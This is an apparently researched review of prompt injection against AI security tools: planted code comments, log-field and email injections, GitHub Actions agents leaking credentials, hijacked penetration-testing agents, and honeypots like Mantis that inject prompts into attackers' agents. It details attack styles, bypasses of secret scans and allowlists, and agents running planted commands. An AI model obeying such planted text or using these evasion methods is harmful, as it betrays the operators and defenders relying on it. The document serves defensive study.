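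The three researchers, from the Naval Postgraduate School in California, chose these sentences with a genetic algorithm. It starts with a list of candidate pairs and scores each by the probability that the model gives the answer the attacker wants. It keeps the best pairs, mixes their parts, replaces some words with synonyms and repeats until the attack works. It needs access to these probabilities, so the researchers ran it on Qwen3-8B, a small open model.

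All four test programs fooled Qwen3-8B. One program printed a greeting, but the model reported that it calculated Fibonacci numbers. The same files also fooled GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model on which the researchers had not run the algorithm. With an additional tool, GPT-OSS-120B found the greeting in the program's printed text but still described the wrong program.

The result shows that this kind of deception can carry over to another model, but not how often it works. The four programs were toys, not malware, and Crawford and colleagues did not test any commercial models. They also note that simple trial and error can find suitable sentences, so we cannot tell how much the algorithm added. Ghidra cuts off strings longer than 2,048 characters, which limits how elaborate the false program can be. A human analyst would easily notice such a long, unnecessary string.

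### Claims that surround the code

A code reviewer built on a language model often sees who wrote a change, the description that came with it and the results of earlier scans. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) kept the code fixed and changed only this context. They gave eight models a reassuring and an alarming version of each kind of context, with code in three programming languages, and measured how far the verdicts moved between the two. The wording of the task had the largest average effect, moving verdicts by 33.2%. An earlier scan result moved them by 23.5%, and the author's reputation by 18.4%.

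These figures don't measure how often an attack would succeed, because an attacker would use only the reassuring version, and its effect compared with neutral context could be smaller. The largest effect came from text in the task, which the defender normally writes, so it is the hardest for an attacker to exploit. The alarming versions did not make the models better at finding flaws, because the models flagged more code of every kind, often without identifying the actual vulnerability.

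In a simulated review pipeline, Shahriar and colleagues then forged both the information about a code change and a report from an earlier scan. Together, the forgeries suppressed up to 97% of the vulnerabilities the models had previously detected. This was the most extreme result, and the forged text contained only ordinary-looking claims, with no command to the model. The attack works only if the pipeline accepts an attacker's scan report as genuine, which a well-designed harness should prevent.

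*When AI Agrees Too Much* (2026) describes similar attacks on two commercial reviewers, Claude Code and CodeRabbit. The researchers put 33 known vulnerabilities back into software projects and used a language model to write persuasive descriptions of the changes. One description contained a formal-looking proof that nobody could bypass the software's access controls, and the reviewer rated the change's security 10 out of 10. Context helped the defender in another project, where the message attached to the original fix began with a prominent warning that the fix was critical to security, which steered the reviewer against undoing it.

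### Why the results differ

Whether the attacker can revise the planted text matters more than any other difference these studies measure, and it helps explain why Thornton got a null result while *ALIBI* reports rates above 90%. Thornton designed the comments once, without seeing how the models responded. When Wu and Nita-Rotaru used a fixed comment, it mostly failed too, but the adaptive attacks succeeded against the same detectors and the same kind of bug.

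The effect also depends on whether the model can check the claim. The rest of the FRUITSHELL script shows that its story about prime numbers is false. But a comment saying that another part of a large program always supplies a valid pointer may be impossible to check from the code provided, and honest programmers often write such comments. This limits how far the vulnerability studies apply to malware, because no fact outside the code makes a reverse shell harmless. Shahriar and colleagues likewise found that flaws requiring reasoning about what the code means were 1.3 to 2 times as susceptible as those with a recognisable pattern.

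The evidence on newer models is mixed. In Thornton's tests, open models missed far more flaws than commercial ones but were no easier to mislead with comments. In Cloudflare's tests, the most vulnerable model was a cheap one, although other cheap models resisted. Current frontier models may not be misled by adaptive comments as often as the detectors in *ALIBI* were, but a model that resists a fixed comment could still be misled by a better attack.

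Separating evidence from instructions in the prompt helps more against crude text than against adaptive comments. When Thornton told the models to treat all comments as untrusted, induced misses fell from 14 to 4, though these numbers are small. Wu and Nita-Rotaru tested a similar warning against adaptive comments, and it more than halved the attack success rate against Vul-RAG but made little difference to the other three detectors. OpenVul and VulTrial often labeled the comment untrusted and later repeated its claim as fact. These comments work by changing what the model treats as true, which a warning about whose instructions to follow does not address.

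The harness can also change the outcome even when the model makes no mistake. *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* (2026) lists ordinary markers that make some harnesses drop a finding, or a whole file if a developer has labelled it machine-generated. An attacker who knows of such a rule does not need to persuade the model. The same paper reports that a planted safety comment made RepoAudit, a code auditing tool, discard a real vulnerability in one of three runs. It suggests that text aimed at how the harness reads the model's answer worked better than arguments that the code was safe. This explanation is plausible, but a test of one vulnerability over three runs is too small to establish it.

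### A nuisance or a growing threat

Fetterman considers today's planted text manageable. He thinks defenders should keep their AI analysts but build them to treat everything in a sample as evidence. Refusal triggers are not a "magical bypass", according to the post about them on Schneier on Security. This view fits Thornton's results, the failure of Skynet's text, and Cloudflare's tests with heavy repetition, in which the planted text often exposed the malware.

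Most of this evidence comes from text that nobody had tested against its target. Check Point predicted in 2025 that such attacks would become more polished, and the *ALIBI* results show how much an attacker gains by revising the text. A technique that succeeds in 35% of runs has about a 99% chance of working at least once in ten independent attempts. Real attempts are not independent, because a model that rejects one comment tends to reject similar ones. But an attacker with a copy of the defender's tool can discard the failures and release only the file that worked. The retries in *ALIBI* are therefore a realistic part of the attack, although they make its percentages hard to compare with others.

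Elastic Security Labs' *The Cost of Understanding* describes a week-long project in April 2026 in which engineers at Elastic, a security company, developed ways of disguising programs from Claude Opus 4.6. They had AI write the code and repeatedly test and improve it. They found effective countermeasures cheap and quick to develop, including methods that used up the model's context window or its budget for the analysis. The project shows that repeated testing can produce evasion that works against a strong commercial model, but it gives no success rate for prompt injection because the methods change the program itself and do not rely on planted text.

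The threat from planted text depends partly on how much attackers can learn from the AI tools they want to fool. Anyone can download an open-source tool and test planted text against it thousands of times. A private triage system whose verdicts outsiders never see is a harder target, although Crawford and colleagues' attack also worked on a model they had not optimised it for. The malware found so far shows little sign of such testing, and several malware authors copied FRUITSHELL's comment.

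## Instructions hidden in logs, emails and web pages

A malware author has to get a file to a scanner before an AI analyst will read it, but an attacker can plant text in a log just by contacting a server. Even a failed login adds the attacker's text to the log that the analyst reads.

### Fields an outsider can write

Pandey and Bhujang treat six log fields as places where an outsider can insert text: the user agent, the web address, the username in a login attempt, the domain name in a DNS query, the payload and the raw message. A DNS query looks up the numerical address behind a domain name. The username and the domain name do not have to exist, so an attacker can make up either one to hold a message. The payload is the data sent with a web request, such as the contents of a form, and the raw message is the unprocessed text of the event.

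An attacker can put both an attack and a false explanation for it in one request because the attack rarely needs every field. An SQL injection may need only the web address, so the attacker can use the user agent field to tell the model that the request is an approved test. The server records the request as one log entry, so a SOC that deletes the entry to remove the message also loses its evidence of the attack.

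Cloud storage adds more fields of this kind. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) lists object keys (the names under which a cloud service stores files) and several other values that the client supplies. The paper describes a system that investigates intrusions using decoys, which are fake resources set up to attract intruders. Decoys make the problem worse because an intruder who can write to one can put any text there and expect a defender to read it.

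Many log fields can hold several sentences. *Rogue AI Agents In Your SOCs and SIEMs*, by the security company LevelBlue, points out that the standard for web requests sets no maximum length for the user agent. According to documentation, Windows usernames can have at most 20 characters, but a test machine recorded 120 characters in the username of a failed login and another 120 in the domain name. Microsoft did not think this needed an immediate fix.

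LevelBlue also demonstrated attacks on three unnamed models summarising log entries. In two attacks, text in the web request or the login name made the model replace the attacker's network address with a different one. In the third, the summary wrongly placed a failed login on a workstation called PAYROLL and advised the analyst to investigate the false address. An attacker could use this to keep a SOC busy with the wrong machine. Each demonstration is a single response, so together they show that the attack can work but not how often.

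Tenable, another security company, found the same weakness in Gemini Cloud Assist, a Google product that summarises cloud logs and that customers were already using. Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Gemini Cloud Assist Prompt Injection Vulnerability* (2025) describes how the assistant followed instructions planted in a user agent and could show the customer a phishing link. The customer would see the planted text only after opening the additional details. Infosecurity Magazine's *Gemini Trifecta Highlights Dangers of Indirect Prompt Injection* quotes the researchers as saying that they attacked a mock victim, so this is not a known attack on a customer.

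Tenable reported the flaw in December 2024, and Google announced a fix the following March. Google stopped the product from displaying clickable links in log summaries. This limits what planted text can achieve, but the model can still follow it.

Planted text also has to survive processing between the server and the model. Collection software may cut off long values, change characters or sort the contents of an entry into new fields. In *Poisoning the SOC*, a poster for the DEF CON 34 security conference, Seymour traced planted text through a production SIEM to find out which fields could still steer the agents that read them.

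### The Watchtower experiment

*Poisoning the Watchtower* is the most detailed test of how planted text in logs affects what a model tells an analyst. Pandey and Bhujang generated 200 log entries for each task, 120 recording attacks and 80 recording harmless activity. The attacks included SQL injection, login attempts with stolen passwords, and DNS tunnelling, which smuggles data inside domain-name queries. They added planted text to the end of one randomly chosen field in each malicious entry and left the harmless entries unchanged. They tested GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024.

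They wrote the planted text in four styles:

- A direct override tells the model to disregard its instructions and call the entry benign.
- A false claim of authority, which they call a persona hijack, might be a note from a supposed SOC administrator who has approved the traffic.
- Forged structure, or context manipulation, imitates the harness's own formatting, for example with a fake tag that closes the log entry and a "final" verdict after it.
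- An obfuscated payload is meant to look like encoded text.

The model had to label each entry, summarise it or recommend a response. An attack on a label succeeded if the model called a malicious entry benign. An attack on a recommendation succeeded if the model advised doing nothing or discouraged the analyst from escalating the case. A summary counted as a success for the attacker if it accepted the planted instruction, left out the attack or ended with a benign judgement that the log contradicted.

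Pandey and Bhujang ran every combination under four designs, for a total of 48 conditions. The naive design passes the fields to the model as plain text. The structured design wraps each field in tags and includes a notice to the model that the contents are untrusted data. The sanitised design adds a filter that replaces suspicious phrases. The constrained design keeps the structured prompt, drops the filter and restricts the answer to a fixed form, such as one of three prewritten recommendations.

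### What worked, and against which defence

Direct overrides did not make GPT-4o-mini label any of the 120 malicious entries benign under any of the four designs, although they affected up to 15% of summaries. Imitating encoded text failed in every test. False claims of authority were much more effective. Under the naive design, they made the model label 82 of the 120 malicious entries (68%) benign. The table gives the success rates of the two styles that regularly worked.

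| Design | Labels: false authority | Labels: forged structure | Summaries: false authority | Summaries: forged structure | Recommendations: false authority | Recommendations: forged structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 68% | 17% | 49% | 96% | 34% | 39% |
| Structured | 15% | 17% | 44% | 75% | 11% | 37% |
| Sanitised | 22% | 22% | 35% | 27% | 21% | 8% |
| Constrained | 33% | 16% | 24% | 38% | 20% | 10% |

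The structured prompt cut the success rate of false authority in labels from 68% to 15%, the largest such improvement in the experiment, but it made no difference to forged structure in the same task. The phrase filter helped most against forged structure in summaries, where the success rate fell from 75% to 27%. False authority in labels and recommendations succeeded slightly more often with the filter than without it, but the differences were close to the margin of error.

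A filter that uses the structure of the data may do better than one that looks for phrases. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which crafted requests planted misleading records and so steered the agents running computer systems. A structure-based filter blocked the attacks without harming the agents' normal work.

False authority changed 33% of labels under the constrained design but only 15% under the structured prompt alone, which is hard to explain because the constrained design also uses the structured prompt. The gap is too large to put down to chance. Pandey and Bhujang suggest that when the model has only two answers to choose from, the forged authority tips more of its decisions towards "benign". But they list three labels elsewhere in the paper, and they describe the restriction as applied after the model had produced its output,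 so the rise could partly come from how they converted the model's answers into labels.

Averaged over all styles and tasks, the success rate fell from 26.6% under the naive design to 17.3% with structured prompts, 13.2% with the filter and 11.8% with constrained output. These averages understate the risk of every design because half of the attacks hardly ever worked. The table leaves out those weak attacks, and its figures average 50.5% for the naive design, 23.5% with constrained output and 22.5% with the filter. The filter's overall average is therefore slightly worse than that of constrained output only because of direct overrides, which an attacker who had read these results would have little reason to use.

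### Why summaries fail most often

Forged structure spoiled 96% of summaries under the naive design and 38% under the constrained one. Labelling an entry involves a single choice, but summarising it also involves deciding what is important, what to leave out and how certain to sound, and planted text can influence each of these decisions. In Pandey and Bhujang's example, the log entry contained an obvious SQL injection, followed by planted text that imitated the end of the log and a final verdict. The model summarised the entry as routine application traffic.

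Counting wrong labels would miss these misleading summaries. In the test where forged structure succeeded 96% of the time, the model explicitly labelled 0% of malicious entries as benign. Constrained output makes such summaries less common, but the model can still choose a reassuring template.

Part of the difference between tasks may come from the broader definition of success for summaries. A model can also leave out an attack even when planted text has no effect on it, and Pandey and Bhujang report no results for malicious entries without planted text. The test with imitation encoded text can serve as a substitute baseline because the imitation failed. None of the 120 summaries in that test counted as a success, so the model seldom left out an attack on its own.

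The same comparison may help explain why forged structure worked. The printed examples of the two styles end with the same false verdict, but one places a fake closing tag before it, while the other places imitation encoding and a familiar override phrase there. The closing tag may have made the verdict look like part of the harness's own output. It's also possible that the override phrase made the other example easier for the model to recognize as an attack.

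Recommendations were harder to corrupt than summaries, but a corrupted recommendation does more direct harm because it labels a real attack as requiring no action. False authority still produced this result for one in five malicious entries under the constrained design.

### Limits of the experiment

All of these figures come from one small, two-year-old model and synthetic logs. Real logs contain truncated values, parser errors and vendor-specific fields, any of which could make planted text more or less effective. Pandey and Bhujang put the margin of error for the main results at 7 to 9 percentage points. The drop from 96% to 27% in summaries is much larger than that, but the difference between 15% and 22% in labels is within the margin.

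The test of obfuscated text is also weaker than its name suggests. Pandey and Bhujang wrote "base64", the name of a common encoding, in front of an ordinary sentence and encoded nothing, so the failure of this text does not show how a model would respond to an encoded instruction. The attacker also could not see the model's answers and revise the text, an ability that made a large difference in the studies of comments in code.

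Findings about prompt injection can quickly become outdated. Pandey and Bhujang built a simple simulator based on earlier research and compared it with the real model. The simulator predicted that direct overrides would suppress 92% of malicious labels under the naive design, but the real figure was 0%. Pandey and Bhujang's own figures may be just as poor a guide to a later model.

### Evidence from newer models

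Nobody appears to have repeated the Watchtower experiment on newer models. The closest evidence comes from two studies with different tasks, and neither includes a model released after early 2026.

*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested eight models as agents that read cloud logs and could run commands to repair a fault. Shah wrote 32 pieces of planted text and tried each one five times on every model. An attack counted as successful if the first dangerous command the agent tried to run was the planted one, word for word. This measures whether a model follows planted instructions, not whether it recognises an intrusion. Attacks succeeded in 86% of runs with Llama 3.3 70B, slightly more than half with Gemini 2.5 Pro and with GPT-4o, 9% with Claude Opus 4.6, and none with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

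Llama also tried to run dangerous commands in 44% of runs with harmless logs, apparently because it treats any command in a log as an instruction. When Shah told the agents to investigate and report without making repairs, Llama's rate fell to 30% and no other model's exceeded 2%.

The style of the text mattered here too. In all five runs, GPT-4o rejected an example that openly announced an override, but obeyed another because that example cited an invented company procedure. This agrees with the Watchtower results, in which crude orders failed but text claiming false authority often succeeded.

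Counting obeyed commands can miss an attack's influence, much as counting "benign" labels does. Sonnet 4.6 never ran a planted command, but it ran some other dangerous command in 19% of the attack runs, compared with none of its 50 runs with harmless logs. Shah found that the log format also hid planted text from commercial filters. Microsoft's Prompt Shield caught one of the 32 texts and Google's Model Armor caught none, but both recognised the same texts when Shah removed the surrounding formatting.

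Nakajima (2026), in *The Dark Side of Autonomy*, studied a task closer to SOC work, in which an agent used the forensic tool Velociraptor to look for signs of an intruder on a Windows computer. Nakajima planted text in a scheduled task, an entry that tells Windows to start a program at a set time. The text imitated the end of the tool's output and then gave a fake order, supposedly from a security administrator, to report that the scan had found no threat.

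The attack's success rate depended heavily on how the analyst worded the request. Nakajima tested four wordings on four models, running each combination 50 times. When the analyst formally requested an answer in a fixed format, the attack never succeeded on three models and succeeded 12% of the time on the fourth. With less formal requests, the success rate varied widely between models, and the attack almost always succeeded on one of them.

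Nakajima credits the fixed format, which seems at odds with the Watchtower experiment, where constraining the output helped only modestly. But the formal request also divided the job into steps and included a sample answer that already marked the machine as suspicious. The models may have reached the right verdict because of that sample rather than the evidence. If so, they would also have flagged clean machines as suspicious, which a test on clean machines would reveal.

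### Phishing emails written for AI filters

Some email filters now use a language model to judge whether a message is malicious. A phisher can put instructions to that model in the email and hide them from the recipient by setting the font size to zero or matching the text colour to the background.

One such message, dated 6 September 2025, supposedly contained an invoice from Booking.com. According to SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners*, the security company StrongestLayer found hidden instructions in it for a language model to classify the email as benign. The hidden text included a finished assessment that rated the risk as low. The attachment exploited a Windows flaw from 2022 to download a second file, which contained more text for a model. StrongestLayer's chief technology officer considers AI security tools susceptible to such text, but SC Media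 does not report that it worked against any particular product.

A slightly older phishing email contained hidden prompts meant to keep an AI analyst busy. Its subject line was dated 20 August 2025, and it warned recipients that their password was about to expire. A researcher called Anurag found the prompts, as Cyber Security News' *New Gmail Phishing Attack Uses AI Prompt Injection to Evade Detection* reported. TechNadu's *Gmail Hidden Prompts Suggest Attackers Attempt AI Prompt Injection* explains that such prompts can draw a model into long reasoning, which may delay its verdict or lead it to the wrong one.

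Most of the hidden text that the email security company Sublime finds contains no instructions. In May 2026, Bertiger and Wescott of Sublime described a fake cloud-storage notice padded with text from a real Adidas newsletter, and a fake health-insurance message padded with an office conversation from a romance novel. The senders hoped a filter would judge the whole message by its harmless part. Bertiger and Wescott call this indirect prompt injection, but it is closer to an adversarial example, because the text changes the model's judgement without instructing it. Spammers padded messages with innocent words long before language models existed.

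Bertiger and Wescott say the familiar "ignore previous instructions" attack accounts for less than 1%, apparently of the prompt injections they see rather than of all email. Sublime's software caught both padded messages, and its AI analyst's output mentioned the irrelevant story in one of them. Wescott told IT Brew that he had seen a few dozen unique cases in one week, but added, "We did not see it work." This testimony is useful but incomplete, because a company has no record of the messages its own filter wrongly let through unless somebody reports them.

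In June 2026, Sublime published *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* (Scholten and Filar, 2026), which describes what looked like a more advanced attack, a phishing email with a second block of text far below the visible message. This text lists the open tabs of a Microsoft Edge browser, explains in the first person how an AI assistant uses this information, and ends with a promise to ignore any embedded instructions. Scholten and Filar believe the phisher wanted a scanner to mistake the text for its own reasoning and overlook the malicious link. Ye and colleagues' experiments with forged reasoning suggest that this could work.

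The text may also have got into the emails by accident. It begins with a remark about avoiding a feature that old HTML editors skip, which sounds like part of a phisher's request to an AI tool for help with the layout. The rest resembles the background information that a browser assistant receives along with a request. The text is in small grey type that a recipient could read by scrolling down, and it contains no request for a benign verdict. Sublime's software flagged the emails as malicious.

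A search for prompt injection can easily find something else. Microsoft (2026) searched email for "ASCII smuggling", in which an attacker writes a message in Unicode characters that screens do not display but a language model can read. The first version of the search kept matching the flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales, which use the same invisible characters. After Microsoft excluded those emojis, most of the remaining matches came from email gateways and other researchers' tests.

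The number of matches then jumped from about 21,000 messages on 8 February 2026 to more than 1.3 million the next day, and the wave lasted about three months. Nearly all of it was phishing that offered business loans. The senders had put an invisible character in the middle of words such as "funding" so that a filter searching for the whole word would miss it. Other layers of protection, such as sender reputation checks, flagged over 99% of the messages. The messages that Microsoft examined contained no hidden instructions, so counting every match as an attempted prompt injection would have wrongly suggested a surge in such attacks.

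Some hidden text is written for the recipient's AI assistant instead of the filter. 0din, a bug bounty programme for AI systems, described hidden text that manipulates Google Gemini's email summaries to steal passwords or lure the reader into a fraudulent phone call. Gibney reports in *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run* that hidden text took over an unprotected email summariser in every laboratory run. These tests show that hidden text can corrupt a summary, but not that it can get a phishing email past a filter.

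Steve Wilson, an AI security specialist, told ReversingLabs that there are signs that attackers are experimenting with indirect injection and that underground communities are selling tools for it. But he had not seen evidence that it was "a routine, large-scale email attack technique yet".

### Web pages and advertisements

Companies that sell advertising space have to check whether advertisements lead to scams, and some may use a language model to do it. In December 2025, Unit 42 found a web page that seems designed to deceive such a model. The page sold "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. Hidden text instructed an AI reviewer to approve the advertisement and said that a compliance team had already validated it.

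The page's author made 24 attempts to plant this message. Some copies were hidden by their size, colour or position. Others were encoded, split across several parts of the page or translated into other languages. One piece of code waited before decoding the text, so a scanner that checked only the page as it first loaded would miss it. Another attempt used forged structure, imitating the end of a block of data and adding a false "approved" result.

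This repetition can help because one tool may read the page's source while another reads the text on the screen, and the author needs only one copy to reach the model. It could also backfire, as heavy repetition did with some models in Cloudflare's tests. The author labelled the techniques as numbered layers in the page's code, which looks more like the work of someone going through a list of known tricks than of someone who had studied a particular advertising platform.

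The evidence shows only that someone tried to use the page to bypass AI advertisement review, although Unit 42 calls it the first real-world bypass. The company says it knows of no confirmed case of such an attack succeeding against an ad checker in use.

The other web pages Unit 42 describes mostly target shopping agents, chatbots and web scrapers. One has instructions for an AI agent to send $5,000 through PayPal, and another has instructions for AI recruiters to rate the site's owner as extremely qualified. A third has instructions to write the word "cabbage" five million times. A phishing site that impersonates a betting company includes text calling it the only trusted source, to get AI search tools to recommend it. That case is the most relevant to security teams after the fake glasses, because a model that relied on the claim could send people to the phishing site.

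Unit 42 grades these pages by what their creators wanted rather than by outcome. A hidden comment that tells an AI to delete its database therefore counts as critical, even if it was meant as a joke and no AI with database access ever reads it. The most common aim, at 28.6% of detections, was to make a model produce irrelevant output. Data destruction came next at 14.2%. Attempts to get past content moderation, which include the glasses page, made up 9.5% according to the article's text and 5.5% according to its chart. Another 8.1% tried to stop an AI from processing the page, some of them with refusal triggers that set off its safety filters.

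In the pages that Unit 42 detected, about 38% of the planted text was in plain view, and 85% relied on persuasion, such as a claim to special authority or a request presented as a security update or a compliance task. Technical tricks were much rarer, with attempts to break out of a data format at 7%. These figures are shares of the detected pages, given without a total, so they don't show how common such pages are.

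## Attacks on security agents that can take actions

An agent that can run commands or call other services may follow instructions planted in text it reads, using the permissions its owner gave it. Many agents also hold credentials, such as access tokens and API keys for paid model calls. An attacker who gets a copy of one can keep using it without the agent until someone revokes it.

### Code reviewers in the build system

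GitHub, a site where developers host code, offers GitHub Actions, which runs automated jobs that build, test and check a project. A job can start whenever someone opens an issue (a bug report or request) or a pull request (a proposed change to the code), and on a public project that person can be a stranger. Some maintainers now use AI agents in these jobs to sort issues, label pull requests or look for vulnerabilities. The agent then reads a stranger's text on a machine that may hold the project's credentials.

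Daelman's *PromptPwnd* gives an example from the project behind Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent. The project used the agent to triage its own issues, and the harness put each issue's title and body into the prompt through environment variables, which are named values that a program receives when it starts. This kept the computer from running the text as a command, but the model could still obey instructions in it. The agent could comment on issues and edit them, and it had access to a Gemini key, a Google Cloud token and a GitHub token.

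Daelman, who works for the security company Aikido, tested the attack on a private copy of the project with test credentials. The planted text came after an ordinary complaint about a login button and imitated an extra file of instructions for the agent. The model followed these instructions and rewrote the issue to include two of the credentials. Any visitor could have read them if this had happened on the public project. The agent used only tools its owner had allowed, which included editing issues because that is part of triage. Google fixed the flaw within four days of Aikido's report.

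Aikido says the same pattern affected at least five Fortune 500 companies, which it does not name. Aikido sells a scanner for such flaws, and it had confirmed a way to exploit only some of the workflows. By default, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex do not start in GitHub Actions for a user who cannot already change the project's code. A stranger can attack only if a maintainer has switched off this check and, for Codex, a second protection. With the check off for Claude Code, Aikido could almost always get the agent to leak a privileged token, even when the harness left the stranger's text out of the prompt and Claude fetched it with its own tools.

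*Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (Guan, April 2026) describes similar attacks on three agents, one of which is a security tool. Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University helped Guan, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*. The vendors paid a bounty for each report.

| Agent | Location of the planted text | Vendor's response | Bounty |
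|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review | Title of a pull request | Blocked one command and added security advice to the documentation | $100 |
| Gemini CLI Action | Title of an issue and the comments under it | Accepted the report | $1,337 |
| GitHub Copilot Agent | Hidden part of an issue | First closed the report as a known issue, then reopened and resolved it | $500 |

Claude Code Security Review checks pull requests for vulnerabilities. Its harness copied the pull request's title straight into the prompt and did not limit the agent's tools. Guan wrote a title that made the agent search the machine's running programs for credentials and report them as a "security finding". The harness posted the finding under the pull request, where an attacker could read it. The credentials also appeared in the job's log, which an attacker could check without leaving a visible trace in the discussion.

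Anthropic rated the flaw 9.4 out of 10 on CVSS, the usual severity scale, but said that the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". Anthropic blocked the command that Guan had used to list the running programs, but Guan points out that another common command still reveals the same information.

GitHub's agent had the most protection. It withheld credentials from the commands it ran, scanned its changes for secrets before publishing them, and could connect only to approved sites. Guan got past all three. The commands could still read the credentials from other programs on the same machine, and encoding the credentials hid them from the scan. The agent then sent them out through GitHub, which had to be an approved site for the agent to work. This attack did require a victim to assign the issue to Copilot. The instructions were in a part of the issue that GitHub does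 not display, so the victim would have seen only a harmless request.

Neither Daelman nor Guan gives a success rate, and both describe researchers' tests rather than thefts by criminals. GitHub Actions also withholds secrets by default from pull requests from an outsider's copy of a project, although some projects override this. However, Lyons (2026), in *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds*, reported that none of the three vendors had published an advisory or assigned a CVE, the public identifier companies use to track flaws. Users therefore had little reason to check their versions, and Guan told Lyons that some were still tied to a vulnerable one.

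According to Daelman, the attackers behind the second Shai-Hulud worm started it with credentials they had stolen from two software projects through a flaw in GitHub Actions. That theft did not depend on an AI agent, but an agent that leaks a project's tokens could let an attacker start a similar worm.

### Penetration testers that read a hostile server's replies

A penetration tester attacks a client's systems, with permission, to find weaknesses before a criminal does. An AI penetration testing agent runs commands on the human tester's computer, reads the target's responses and decides what to try next. Whoever controls the target therefore writes much of what the agent reads.

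Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, tested prompt injection on CAI, an open framework for security agents that Mayoral-Vilches helped develop. Rynning had found the flaw and reported it. In their main example, the agent asks the server for basic information and gets an ordinary reply. It then fetches the web page, which contains a note describing a supposed vulnerability and an encoded command for exploiting it. The agent decodes the command and reports that it has found a vulnerability. The command would open a reverse shell from the tester's computer to the attacker's. The agent was ready to run it less than 20 seconds after first contacting the server, but the researchers stopped it at that point.

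A suspicious command would make most assistants wary, but an AI penetration tester looks for such things because its operator has told it to exploit weaknesses. Its own commands also normally look like attacks. In another version of the attack, the agent sent its environment variables, including an API key, to the hostile server. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning warn that someone could set up a tempting server and collect keys from every security team whose agent connects to it.

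The paper tested 14 versions of the attack ten times each, and 128 of the 140 attempts (91.4%) succeeded. Plain instructions to run a command always worked. Encoded commands worked in 39 of 40 attempts, and instructions disguised as comments or documentation worked in 7 of 10. The paper also claims a 100% success rate, but this only means that each of the 14 versions worked at least once.

CAI already marked the server's replies as data, but the attacks still succeeded. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning think the model took the marking as a sign that the content was trustworthy. They do not compare marked with unmarked replies, so the marking may have had no effect.

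They then added stronger guardrails, which search web replies for signs of injection, stop the agent from writing scripts that decode and run hidden commands, and check commands before they run. The agent can also work inside a container, an isolated environment that limits damage to the rest of the computer. With the guardrails on, none of the 140 attempts succeeded, and the average delay was about 12 milliseconds.

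This is a good result against known attacks, but the test used the same 14 versions that the guardrails were built to stop. One filter looks for a phrase that appears in the paper's own examples, so an attacker could try rewording that phrase. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning call the protection fragile and expect new model abilities to create ways around it. Any keys the agent needs for its work also remain at risk, because they have to be available inside the container.

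### Prompt injection as a defence

An ordinary company's server can take over a criminal's agent in the same way that a hostile server can take over a security company's. *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) presents Mantis, a system based on this idea. Mantis adds decoys, such as a file server that accepts anonymous logins or a login page with an obvious SQL injection flaw, to a real server. When an agent exploits a decoy, Mantis inserts a prompt injection into the next reply, using formatting codes that hide it from a person at a terminal or browser but not from the model.

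Waiting for the break-in gives Mantis evidence that the visitor is hostile. It also helps Mantis steer the agent, which the researchers found was easier once the agent had made some progress. They also found that text that fit the agent's goal worked better than an order to ignore its instructions. Mantis therefore congratulates the agent on nearly succeeding and offers it a last step.

In the more aggressive mode, this step opens a reverse shell from the attacker's computer to the defender's. Agents sometimes refused an obvious reverse-shell command, so Mantis has them download and run a file without looking inside it. The milder mode, a tarpit, sends the agent into a fake file system where every folder contains more folders with names that suggest passwords or backups. Mantis can list thousands of folders at a time. Since AI companies charge by the token, each listing makes the attack more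 expensive.

The main tests used three attacking agents running on GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet against three practice machines rated "very easy". Without Mantis, the agents broke into the machines in 60% to 100% of runs, depending on the setup. With Mantis, they succeeded in less than 3% of runs, and Mantis achieved its own goal in about 95%. Easy machines are a harder test for the defence because the agent may find the real weakness before the decoy. When Mantis failed, it was usually because the agent could not exploit the decoy, gave up on it and never received the planted text.

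The decoys alone may explain part of the fall in successful break-ins. Pasquini and his co-authors compared Mantis with an undefended machine, and an agent limited to 30 rounds could waste many of them on a decoy that contained no planted text. The successful reverse shells are better evidence that the injection itself worked, because an agent would be unlikely to open one to the defender by chance. Because of the 30-round limit, the tests show only that the tarpit held agents for the rest of a short test, not that they would continue indefinitely, as the paper states.

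*Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* was one of several projects on this idea in late 2024. *Countering Autonomous Cyber Threats* (2024) describes planting text in the greeting of a remote login service, where an attacking agent would read it during its first scan of the machine. The text reaches the agent earlier than Mantis does, but it also reaches anyone else who scans the machine.

#### Risks and later work

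Taking over an attacker's computer raises legal and ethical problems, as the Mantis paper acknowledges. The computer may belong to someone the attacker has hacked, or to a penetration tester hired by another department, since an authorised agent would exploit a decoy too. A careful criminal can also run the agent in an isolated environment, where a reverse shell gives the defender little. The tarpit avoids the worst of these problems because it only wastes the agent's time and its operator's money.

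The technique also depends on prompt injection, which developers increasingly train models and build harnesses to resist. Mantis worked on models from 2024. By November 2026, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) were therefore designing traps that work without prompt injection, described in *Say Shibboleth*. They also consider hacking back unsuitable for general use. Pasquini had led the work on Mantis, and Reworr had helped build an early honeypot (a decoy system for attracting intruders) that used planted text to detect AI agents.

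A Shibboleth trap makes an attacking agent reveal information about itself to get something it is seeking. For example, a fake service might offer access keys but first require the agent to name its model, write a short record of a change and wait for a slow reply. The wording of the record helps identify the model, and the way the agent handles the delay helps identify its harness. The system picked the right model out of 15 in 90–92% of cases on two traps, and the right harness out of four in 92%. Agents told to give a false name still provided useful clues through their writing. The traps help defenders identify the software behind an attack, but they do not stop the attack.

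*Optional Traps* (2026) gives a similar reason for avoiding planted text. It tests ordinary fake files and a canary credential, which raises an alarm when anyone uses it, so the defence doesn't depend on how a particular model reacts to a prompt. One experiment also separates the effect of the deception from the effect of fixing a real weakness, which few earlier studies did.

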